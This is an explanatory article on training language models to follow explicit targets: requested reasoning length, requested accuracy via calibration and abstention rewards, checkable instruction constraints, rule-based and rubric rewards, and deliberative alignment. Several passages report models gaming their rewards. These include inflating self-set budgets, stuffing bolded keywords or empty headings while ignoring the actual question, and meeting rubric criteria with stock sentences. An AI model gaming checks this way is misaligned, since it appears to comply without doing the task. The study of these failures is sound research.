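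Outside mathematics, even the average length was far from the number requested. The largest errors came from requests for long reasoning on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probably because extra reasoning helps little with questions that depend on recall. More training reduced most of the errors but made answers slightly less accurate at long lengths. The researchers suggest that stricter control leaves the model less freedom to reason for longer on hard problems.

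### What length control costs in accuracy

The main baseline was S1, which controls length without further training by cutting the reasoning off at the limit or inserting the word "Wait" to make the model continue. With a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 was more than twice as accurate as S1 on the mathematics problems, a difference of 20 to 25 percentage points. S1 often stopped the model mid-calculation, whereas L1 had learned to finish within the limit.

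A comparison with the same starting model, trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length requests, shows more clearly how length requests affect scores. L1-Exact scored about one percentage point lower than this model, and L1-Max matched it. L1-Max often needed half as many tokens as L1-Exact because it could stop early on easy problems.

One published example shows how extra tokens can help. The problem required adding 104,976 and 186,624. When asked for 512 tokens, L1-Exact wrote 391,600 as the sum and gave a final answer of about 625.6. When asked for 3,600, it added the numbers correctly and got the right answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in answers of about 4,000 tokens as in answers of about 500.

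The link between length and accuracy carried over to subjects outside the training data. On graduate-level science questions and law school admission tests, accuracy rose with the number of tokens roughly as it did in mathematics. The rise was less regular on MMLU.

### SelfBudgeter and BudgetThinker

In *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a token budget before it starts its solution, or the user supplies one. The reward drops to its minimum if the solution's length differs from the budget by more than a set fraction. Within the permitted range, the reward is highest for the shortest correct answers and the longest wrong ones, to encourage more reasoning on problems the model fails. When the range was fixed and wide, the model learned to inflate its budgets so that its answers fell at the short end of the range. Li and colleagues therefore narrowed the range steadily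 during training.

On two mathematics benchmarks, about 96% to 98% of the solutions from one version were within 50% of the budget the model had set itself. In a smaller analysis, 65% were within 20%. The model followed budgets chosen by users less closely. The average length rose linearly with the requested budget but did not equal it, and the line started higher for harder problems. Li and colleagues suggest using a formula to calculate which budget to request for a desired length, which would have to differ between easy and hard problems.

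Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, argue that one instruction at the start is not enough. Their program inserts a special token after each eighth of the budget, and they train the model to use these tokens to track how much remains. The length part of the reward penalises overruns 16 times as heavily as underuse. An answer 10% under the budget loses 1% of this part, one 10% over loses 16%, and one 25% over loses all of it.

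After the full training, 95.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the MATH-500 problems ended within a budget of 4,000 tokens, but only 79.8% ended within 2,000. The program cut off the rest and prompted the model for a final answer. Training with the reminders produced higher accuracy than the same training without them, so the reminders did more than help the model stop in time.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

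A single answer is either right or wrong, so to follow a number for accuracy, a model has to judge its chance of being right and act on that judgement. Prompting alone doesn't reliably make it do this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested existing models by instructing them to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. The result depended on the wording. When the threshold was 100%, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of the 20 paraphrases tested.

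A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence, using a reward that makes honesty pay. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and then writes $\hat{s}$, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of that estimate:

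$$r = a - (\hat{s} - a)^2$$

The squared error is known as the Brier score, after a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If the true chance of being right is $s$, the expected reward is

$$s - \big[s(1-\hat{s})^2 + (1-s)\hat{s}^2\big] = s^2 - (\hat{s} - s)^2$$

The last term is smallest when $\hat{s} = s$. If the true chance is 70%, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.40 for stating 100%, and 0.45 for stating 50%. When $\hat{s} = s$, the average reward is $s^2$, which grows with $s$, so giving the answer most likely to be right maximises it.

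A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 70% confidence, but only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

A proper scoring rule can still reward wrong answers when the model also chooses the answer. If the reward were only the Brier score, a model could give an obviously wrong answer, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score. Adding a correctness reward removes this incentive for the Brier score, but not for the logarithmic score, another proper rule, whose penalties have no upper limit. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that honestly stated a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero it would get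 for a deliberately wrong answer. Under RLCR, the honest model would earn 0.25 on average.

### RLCR compared with correctness-only training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They also trained versions on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The researchers measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

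| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

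This comparison favours RLCR, because the other model was not trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline used a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the six other datasets. RLCR did better with only one model, but its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

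A low calibration error also doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have no calibration error. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

RLCR's prompt also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues removed this analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and the average answer became less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

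Accuracy fell further in later tests. In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics from 56.9% to 54.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though calibration improved for both models. The proof that honest confidence does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Lee and Lee recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer.

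### From stated confidence to a requested accuracy

With RLCR, a separate program has to enforce a user's threshold by discarding every answer whose stated confidence is too low. The alternative is to train the model itself to choose between answering and responding "I don't know."

The simplest reward for this gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has chance $s$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1$, so it should abstain when $s$ is below one half. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train models to answer factual questions. The table gives its average results over four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents.

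| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL produced far fewer wrong answers than RLHF and slightly more right ones. Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, its rate of right answers was about 8 points lower and its rate of wrong answers was 29 points lower. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious an error is, and a fixed penalty can represent only one level of seriousness.

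A user who wants an accuracy of $p$ needs a penalty that depends on $p$. Kalai and colleagues proposed one in 2025, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $p/(1-p)$. The expected reward for answering is

$$s - (1-s)\,\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s - p}{1 - p}$$

and this is positive only when $s$ is greater than $p$. If the user asks for 80% accuracy, a wrong answer costs 4. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects $0.7 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$ from answering, so it should abstain. With an 85% chance it expects +0.25, so it should answer. If the model judges its chances correctly and follows this rule, every question it answers has at least an 80% chance of a right answer, and its accuracy on those questions will be at least 80%.

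Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this reward, which they call explicit risk thresholding. They drew a random threshold for each training example and stated it in the prompt. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and abstained too often even at a threshold of zero. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from mixing so many thresholds, and went back to training the model to state its confidence. They derived a reward for this by averaging over all possible thresholds. When the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this reward is the same as RLCR's.

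### How GRPO erases the target

He, He and colleagues (2026), most of them at ByteDance, offer a different explanation for the failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trace it to the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

Take a rollout group with six right answers and two wrong ones. If the user asks for 50% accuracy, the rewards are 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The right answers have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. If the user asks for 90%, a wrong answer costs 9. The mean falls to −1.5 and the standard deviation grows to 4.33, but the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. More generally, if a share $\rho$ of the group receives the higher of two rewards, the advantages are

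$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

and neither contains $p$. The same cancellation happens when a group contains only right answers and abstentions, or only wrong answers and abstentions. If all eight outcomes are the same, every advantage is zero.

Groups with all three outcomes are the exception. Suppose a group has four right answers, two wrong answers and two abstentions. With a 50% target, an abstention has an advantage of −0.30, so training discourages it. With a 90% target, its advantage is +0.42, so training encourages it. The model needs to learn this difference, but such groups were rare and became rarer during training. He et al. doubled the group size from 8 to 16 to produce more of them, but the model still failed to respond to the target.

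Length requests don't have this problem because they change how responses rank by reward. Under any confidence target, right answers rank above abstentions, and abstentions above wrong answers. Changing the target changes only the gaps between the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference when there are only two reward values. The same algebra applies to TruthRL, so its penalty of 1 may have had less influence on when the model abstained than one would expect from the formula.

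### RLEC: two repairs and a schedule

RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), the method proposed by He and colleagues, first drops the division by the standard deviation and only subtracts the group's mean. A higher target then makes a wrong answer's advantage more negative. But the penalty grows without limit, reaching 99 at a target of 99%, so a few examples with high targets can dominate an update and make training unstable.

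The second repair multiplies all the rewards for a given prompt by $(1-p)^b$. This makes them

$$(1-p)^b \;\text{ for a right answer}, \qquad 0 \;\text{ for an abstention}, \qquad -p(1-p)^{b-1} \;\text{ for a wrong answer}$$

The multiplier is positive and the same for every answer to the prompt, so answering still has a positive expected reward only when $s$ is greater than $p$. A larger $b$ reduces the influence of prompts with high targets. The table gives the advantage of a wrong answer in the group of six right and two wrong answers.

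| Requested accuracy | Ordinary GRPO | RLEC, $b = 0$ | RLEC, $b = 0.5$ | RLEC, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.73 | −1.50 | −1.06 | −0.75 |
| 80% | −1.73 | −3.75 | −1.68 | −0.75 |
| 90% | −1.73 | −7.50 | −2.37 | −0.75 |

With $b = 1$, the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is always 1, so the target again has no effect within this group. Groups that include abstentions still carry some information about the target, but too little in practice. A model trained with $b$ fixed at 1 abstained almost equally often for every target. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. RLEC therefore increases $b$ linearly from 0 to 1 during training.

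The evidence for dropping the standard deviation is strong. When He and colleagues put that division back without changing the rest of RLEC, the model stopped responding to the target. The evidence for the schedule is weaker. With a fixed $b$ of 0.5, the model missed the requested accuracy by slightly less on average, although it took longer to distinguish the targets. The schedule's clearest advantage was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the model solved 19.8% of the problems when it had to answer all of them, compared with 15.6% with the fixed value. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

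### What happens when the user asks for more accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. The prompt contained a target between 0 and 90% and an instruction to write "I am not sure" if the model's confidence was below that target. They then tested each model on eight benchmarks.

Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers therefore fell from about 26 to 10, and right answers fell from about 55 to 41. Models trained with explicit risk thresholding, TruthRL or correctness alone hardly changed their behaviour when the target changed.

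These results count against a 2025 suggestion by Mohamadi and colleagues that one model might lack the capacity to serve users with different attitudes to risk. The control was also fine-grained. On two years of AIME problems, abstention rose steadily as the researchers raised the target one percentage point at a time, and the trend continued up to 95%, beyond the range used in training. RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 10%, so applying a threshold to them gives the same result for a target of 81% as for one of 89%.

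Learning to abstain did little damage to the models' underlying ability. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 57.4% correctly, compared with 58.2% after correctness-only training. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

### Responding to a target and meeting it

When asked for 90% accuracy, the smaller model reached 81%. That is well above the 68% it achieved with the lowest target, but it still means about twice as many wrong answers as the user requested. A model can also meet a target without responding to it. After correctness-only training, the same model solved 93% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so it met every target up to 90%.

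He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the target, counting zero when the model met it, and averaged this shortfall over ten targets from 0 to 90%. A model that was always wrong would have an average shortfall of 45 percentage points. The table gives the shortfall on each benchmark and the smaller RLEC model's accuracy when it had to answer every question.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with no abstentions, 4B | Shortfall, correctness only, 4B | Shortfall, RLEC, 4B | Shortfall, RLEC, 30B |
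|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.5% | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | 67.6% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67.4% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.2% | 17.5 | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.8% | 25.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 14.2% | 29.2 | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 4.8% | 38.9 | 38.1 | 36.8 |

The smaller model's shortfall was only 1.3 points when pooled over all the questions. That figure is low partly because several of the ten targets were easy to meet. A model that missed the 90% target by 9 points and met the other nine would have an average shortfall of 0.9 points.

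The shortfalls were largest on questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, training for an explicit target reduced the smaller model's shortfall by less than one point, and the larger model did little better. Because the models could answer so few of these questions correctly, a well-calibrated model would have abstained on almost all of them when the user asked for high accuracy. Instead, both models kept giving answers that were mostly wrong. On a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target, the smaller model scored below zero on SimpleQA-Verified, AA-Omniscience and GPQA, which is worse than if it had never answered.

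The AIME figure has a different explanation. He et al. count accuracy as zero when a model answers no problems, which adds exactly 9.0 points to the average if it happens at the 90% target. The smaller model may therefore have met every other target and declined every problem at 90%, which would not show a lack of caution.

The same rule affects the comparison with RLCR. The smaller RLCR model had a pooled shortfall of 9.0 points, which is what a model would get if it met the other targets but never stated a confidence of 90%. It scored 0.235 on the measure that weighs right answers against wrong ones, higher than RLEC's 0.214. Among the 30-billion-parameter models, RLEC did better on both measures, with a shortfall of 0.1 points compared with RLCR's 2.5 and a score of 0.261 compared with 0.236.

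The penalty formula guarantees the requested accuracy only if the model correctly estimates its chance of being right. If it behaves as if that chance were 92% on a set of questions where it is actually 60%, it will answer them when the user asks for 90% accuracy, and four in ten answers will be wrong. The reward corrects such errors on the training questions, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not carry over to other subjects.

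If a model responds steadily to the number, users can compensate for a known error. Someone whose requests for 1,000 tokens produce 800 can ask for more, and someone who gets 81% accuracy after asking for 90% can try 95%. They first have to measure the error on their own kind of question. L1's average length error ranged from 3% in mathematics to 41% in general knowledge, so an adjustment that works for one subject may be badly wrong for another.

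## What if the target is a written rule?

Developers state many requirements as sentences instead of numbers, such as "write the second section in German", "apologise briefly when refusing" or "never give a drug dose without advising a check with a pharmacist". To train a model on such a rule, they need a way to decide whether an answer complies. They can write a program that checks the answer, use a second model to judge it, or teach the text of the rule to the model being trained so that it can reason about compliance before it answers.

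### Rules that a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, contains 541 prompts with constraints drawn from 25 templates, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. A short Python function checks each constraint, and the same functions can supply a verifiable reward for training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues attached up to six constraints to ordinary requests and trained models with GRPO. Each answer's reward was a weighted sum of the constraints it met.

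Many models already scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. Researchers built IFBench to test whether these models had learned a general skill or just IFEval's 25 templates. Its 58 constraints appear in neither IFEval nor the researchers' own training data. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the text. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

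The table shows how training with the checkers changed Tülu 3 8B, a small model that had already been trained with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality.

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Trained with the checkers | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Trained with the checkers and a preference reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

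Training improved compliance with unseen constraints by 19 points, but the model still broke more than half of them. Most of that improvement probably came from the 29 new training constraints that the researchers wrote to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. Adding more of IFEval's own templates to the training set raised IFEval scores but had little effect on IFBench scores. Models also did worse on numbers outside their training range. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training had covered that range.

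Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO, using the same prompts and checkers. For DPO, they paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that broke at least one.

| Starting model | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, GRPO | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 76.9% | 85.8% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| After an earlier round of DPO | 79.7% | 89.7% | 29.3% | 30.6% |

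GRPO led DPO by nine or ten points on IFEval but by only one to three on unseen constraints. The lead may be partly because DPO needs a fully compliant answer to learn from. The five models that wrote the candidate answers met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of prompts, and just 2% of those successes were on prompts with five constraints. GRPO can learn from a hard prompt if one answer in the rollout group meets more constraints than another.

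Scores on IFBench have risen since. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists xAI's Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%. But general ability does not guarantee a high score. Ai2 (2026), which built the benchmark, reported in May that three Claude models scored 54% to 59%. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was then near the top of Artificial Analysis' broader index. An analyst at Artificial Analysis suggested that laboratories put more training into coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves exact instruction following.

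### When the reward ignores the task

Training only on constraints lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12 points, as the second row of the earlier table shows. In one prompt, the user asked which discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, and the constraints required certain keywords, highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The checkers did not test whether the response answered the question. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never mentioned the discount.

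Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this with a preference reward model. For answers that met some of their constraints, they added 1 to the reward if the reward model scored the answer above 7 and subtracted 0.5 if it didn't. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than 5. The run with the reward model also used smaller rollout groups, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

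*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) makes the task itself part of the criteria. Its prompts ask for a document with a given outline and attach constraints to individual sections. A section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and explain how the event began. Programs check the word counts, and a language model judges the content. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks (LIFT-Train) and, separately, on IFTrain, the 2025 training set by Pyatkin and colleagues.

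| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each training set mainly improved results on its own kind of test. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise the last two benchmarks, which neither set was designed for, but all the changes there are smaller than two points. Answer length is better evidence. With IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward rose to its maximum. Some late answers consisted of empty headings. LIFT-Train did not cause this collapse, even in a version without outlines whose prompts closely resembled IFTrain's, which suggests that the content criteria made the difference. However,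 those criteria depend on a fallible judge, whose F1 score against human annotators was 0.73.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

An ordinary program can't reliably check a rule such as "a refusal should not sound judgmental". In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described how OpenAI used a language model to check whether responses followed such rules. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since GPT-4.

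The researchers split their policy into propositions that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "criticises the user's values". A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The total reward is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The written policy determines how answers should rank. For a dangerous request, a brief polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, and both rank above compliance. The program then fits the weights $w_i$ so that each better answer leads each worse one by at least a point. If the reward model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5, the rules have to contribute 2.5 points more to the refusal.

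The rules still specify only a ranking, so, as in ordinary RLHF, they do not fix the refusal rate.

Mu and colleagues compared the method with RLHF on safety data from annotators who knew the policy well. The table shows the human evaluation results. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
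| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model had the best F1 score because it refused far fewer harmless requests, but the model trained on human safety data was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 4.0% of the rule-based model's answers contained unsafe content by OpenAI's automatic measure, compared with 0.2% of the other model's. F1 weights harmful answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who considers harmful answers much worse might prefer the model trained on human data.

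The rules took less work to apply and to change. Researchers labelled 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions, whereas the human safety data covered about 6,700 prompts with four rated answers each. Written rules can also correct annotators' habits. Some annotators in one OpenAI experiment preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number when they rated answers to self-harm requests, though the number would not have helped users in other countries.

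The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, so the grader's weaknesses affected the trained model's behaviour.

### Rubric rewards

OpenAI's propositions applied to whole categories of request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to that prompt contains. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

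$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric reward whose only criterion is "the final answer is correct" is an ordinary verifiable reward. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first. The rubric for this prompt has seven criteria, shortened here.

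| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes what the base deficit indicates | Optional | 0.3 |
| Warns against overcorrecting | Pitfall | 0.9 |

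The weights add up to 5.3, so an answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the right dose but omits the patient's data and the optional remark gets the same score. A weighted rubric therefore scores a dangerous mistake the same as two minor omissions whenever their total weights are equal.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the formula, and they used it for most of their comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark scored with rubrics written by doctors.

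| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by 12. In a separate test, removing the categories from the criteria did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), so the fine differences between weights may matter little. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

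These results do not show that rubrics beat preference rewards, because the baselines use a judge model's direct scores rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics, although the gains extended to multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics can complement verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one study in which using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

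A model can exploit a rubric much as it exploits a word counter. The keyword answers above show models gaming programmatic checks. Content criteria are harder to game, but only as far as the judge can tell a real explanation from a superficial one. Several criteria in the medical example are met if the answer mentions or explains something, so a stock sentence might be enough. A fixed rubric also cannot penalise faults it doesn't list.

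### Adjusting one coefficient at a time

A developer may want to change one behaviour without collecting new preferences. In *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters scored candidate answers on each criterion and ranked them according to the constitution. A linear model fitted to the rankings gave each criterion a coefficient.

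The researchers then changed selected coefficients, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each training prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. They measured four effects:

- Raising the coefficient for conservative arguments and lowering the one for liberal arguments moved all three models to the right, including on political topics left out of training. The shifts covered a range similar to the differences among existing models.
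- Raising the coefficient for fulfilling requests made answers more helpful and also more harmful. Developers could choose a point on this trade-off but could not escape it.
- Penalising sycophancy reduced the difference between the ratings a model gave the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. Some difference remained, partly because the scores were imprecise.
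- When the researchers deliberately added gender stereotypes to the preference labels, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models' job recommendations. Rubric rewards passed on very little, because the discrimination criterion records unequal treatment without recording which gender benefits.

The explicit coefficients also showed that the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings had mistakenly given sycophancy a positive coefficient, although Claude's constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, the same incentive would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

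The adjustments were not completely independent. Raising the helpfulness coefficient also made some models more liberal, especially Gemma. A coefficient is still a relative weight, so unlike the constrained methods described earlier, it cannot set a numerical limit.

The training method may also have made the rewards look safer than they are. Each model learned from the best of a fixed set of candidates, so it could not search for new ways to raise its score, which GRPO would have allowed. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger optimisation might lead to reward hacking.

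### Teaching the model the text of the rules

In all these methods, the rules are in the checker or the grader, and the trained model may never be given them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 for its o1 reasoning models, trains the model on the rules themselves. Developers first put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and have the model reason about how it applies to a request. A second model, also given the policy, filters the results. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that passed the filter, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the answers.

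OpenAI reported that this made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Reasoning could help in unfamiliar cases because the model can compare the request with the rule's wording and purpose. IFBench provides some related evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 3.1 to reason before answering, and it scored 54.1%. Tülu 3, which is also built on Llama 3.1 but did not use the reasoning prompt, scored 44.6%. The two models also differed in their earlier training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

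### Can a model state the rules it follows?

If a model could report its own rules, an auditor could ask for them. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using a harmless set of rules. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The supervised version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients. The GRPO version received a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that were absent. Neither training set stated the rules.

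| Test on 100 new dishes | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ingredient list omits all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Model includes a banned ingredient when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients the model names as ones it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Told that it was trained to avoid some ingredients, model names at least one | 65% | 19% | 19% |

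Training taught the models to avoid the ingredients, but it didn't teach them to list those ingredients. It also damaged their knowledge of ordinary cooking. GRPO did more damage than supervised training, probably because its reward depended only on the absence of five words, whereas the supervised examples were otherwise normal recipes.

The last two rows are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than Agarwal suggests. The untrained model had no banned ingredients, but when told that it did, it named at least one by luck 65% of the time. The fall to 19% may therefore mean that training suppressed the words themselves, not that the models lost an ability to describe their own rules.

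Two attempted fixes failed. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients left the average at 0.16 out of 5, and compliance fell to 78%. Agarwal also rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes and including them when describing a chef's recipes. The two goals conflicted throughout training, and the final model used the banned ingredients almost everywhere.

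Agarwal argues that the trained model still had access to its constraints, because its statements about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. But garlic was absent from only 19% of the recipes used for that test. That does not fit a model that omits all five ingredients from about nine recipes in ten, so the accuracy figure is hard to interpret. The study covers one small model and never gave it a written policy to learn, so the results do not carry over directly to deliberative alignment.

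### Inferring rules from examples

Sometimes a developer has examples of good and bad behaviour but no written rule. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, tried to infer the constraint from such examples. They tested this on a five-by-five grid, where an agent read its position as text and chose a direction. The program learned from safe and unsafe routes how likely each move was to lead into a danger zone, then penalised risky moves. Despite the paper's title, the program learned only a set of probabilities in this test, not a written constraint that a person could read and correct.

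With DistilBERT, a small language model, the agent that used learned constraints never entered a danger zone, even after the researchers added a second one, but it reached its goal only 20% of the time. The standard deviation was 40 points over ten runs, as it would be if two runs always succeeded and eight never did, so most of the agents may have avoided danger zones by not moving. With a hand-written constraint, the agent succeeded 90% of the time and entered danger zones 0.08 times per episode, or 0.04 with the second zone.

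### Exact rules or judgement?

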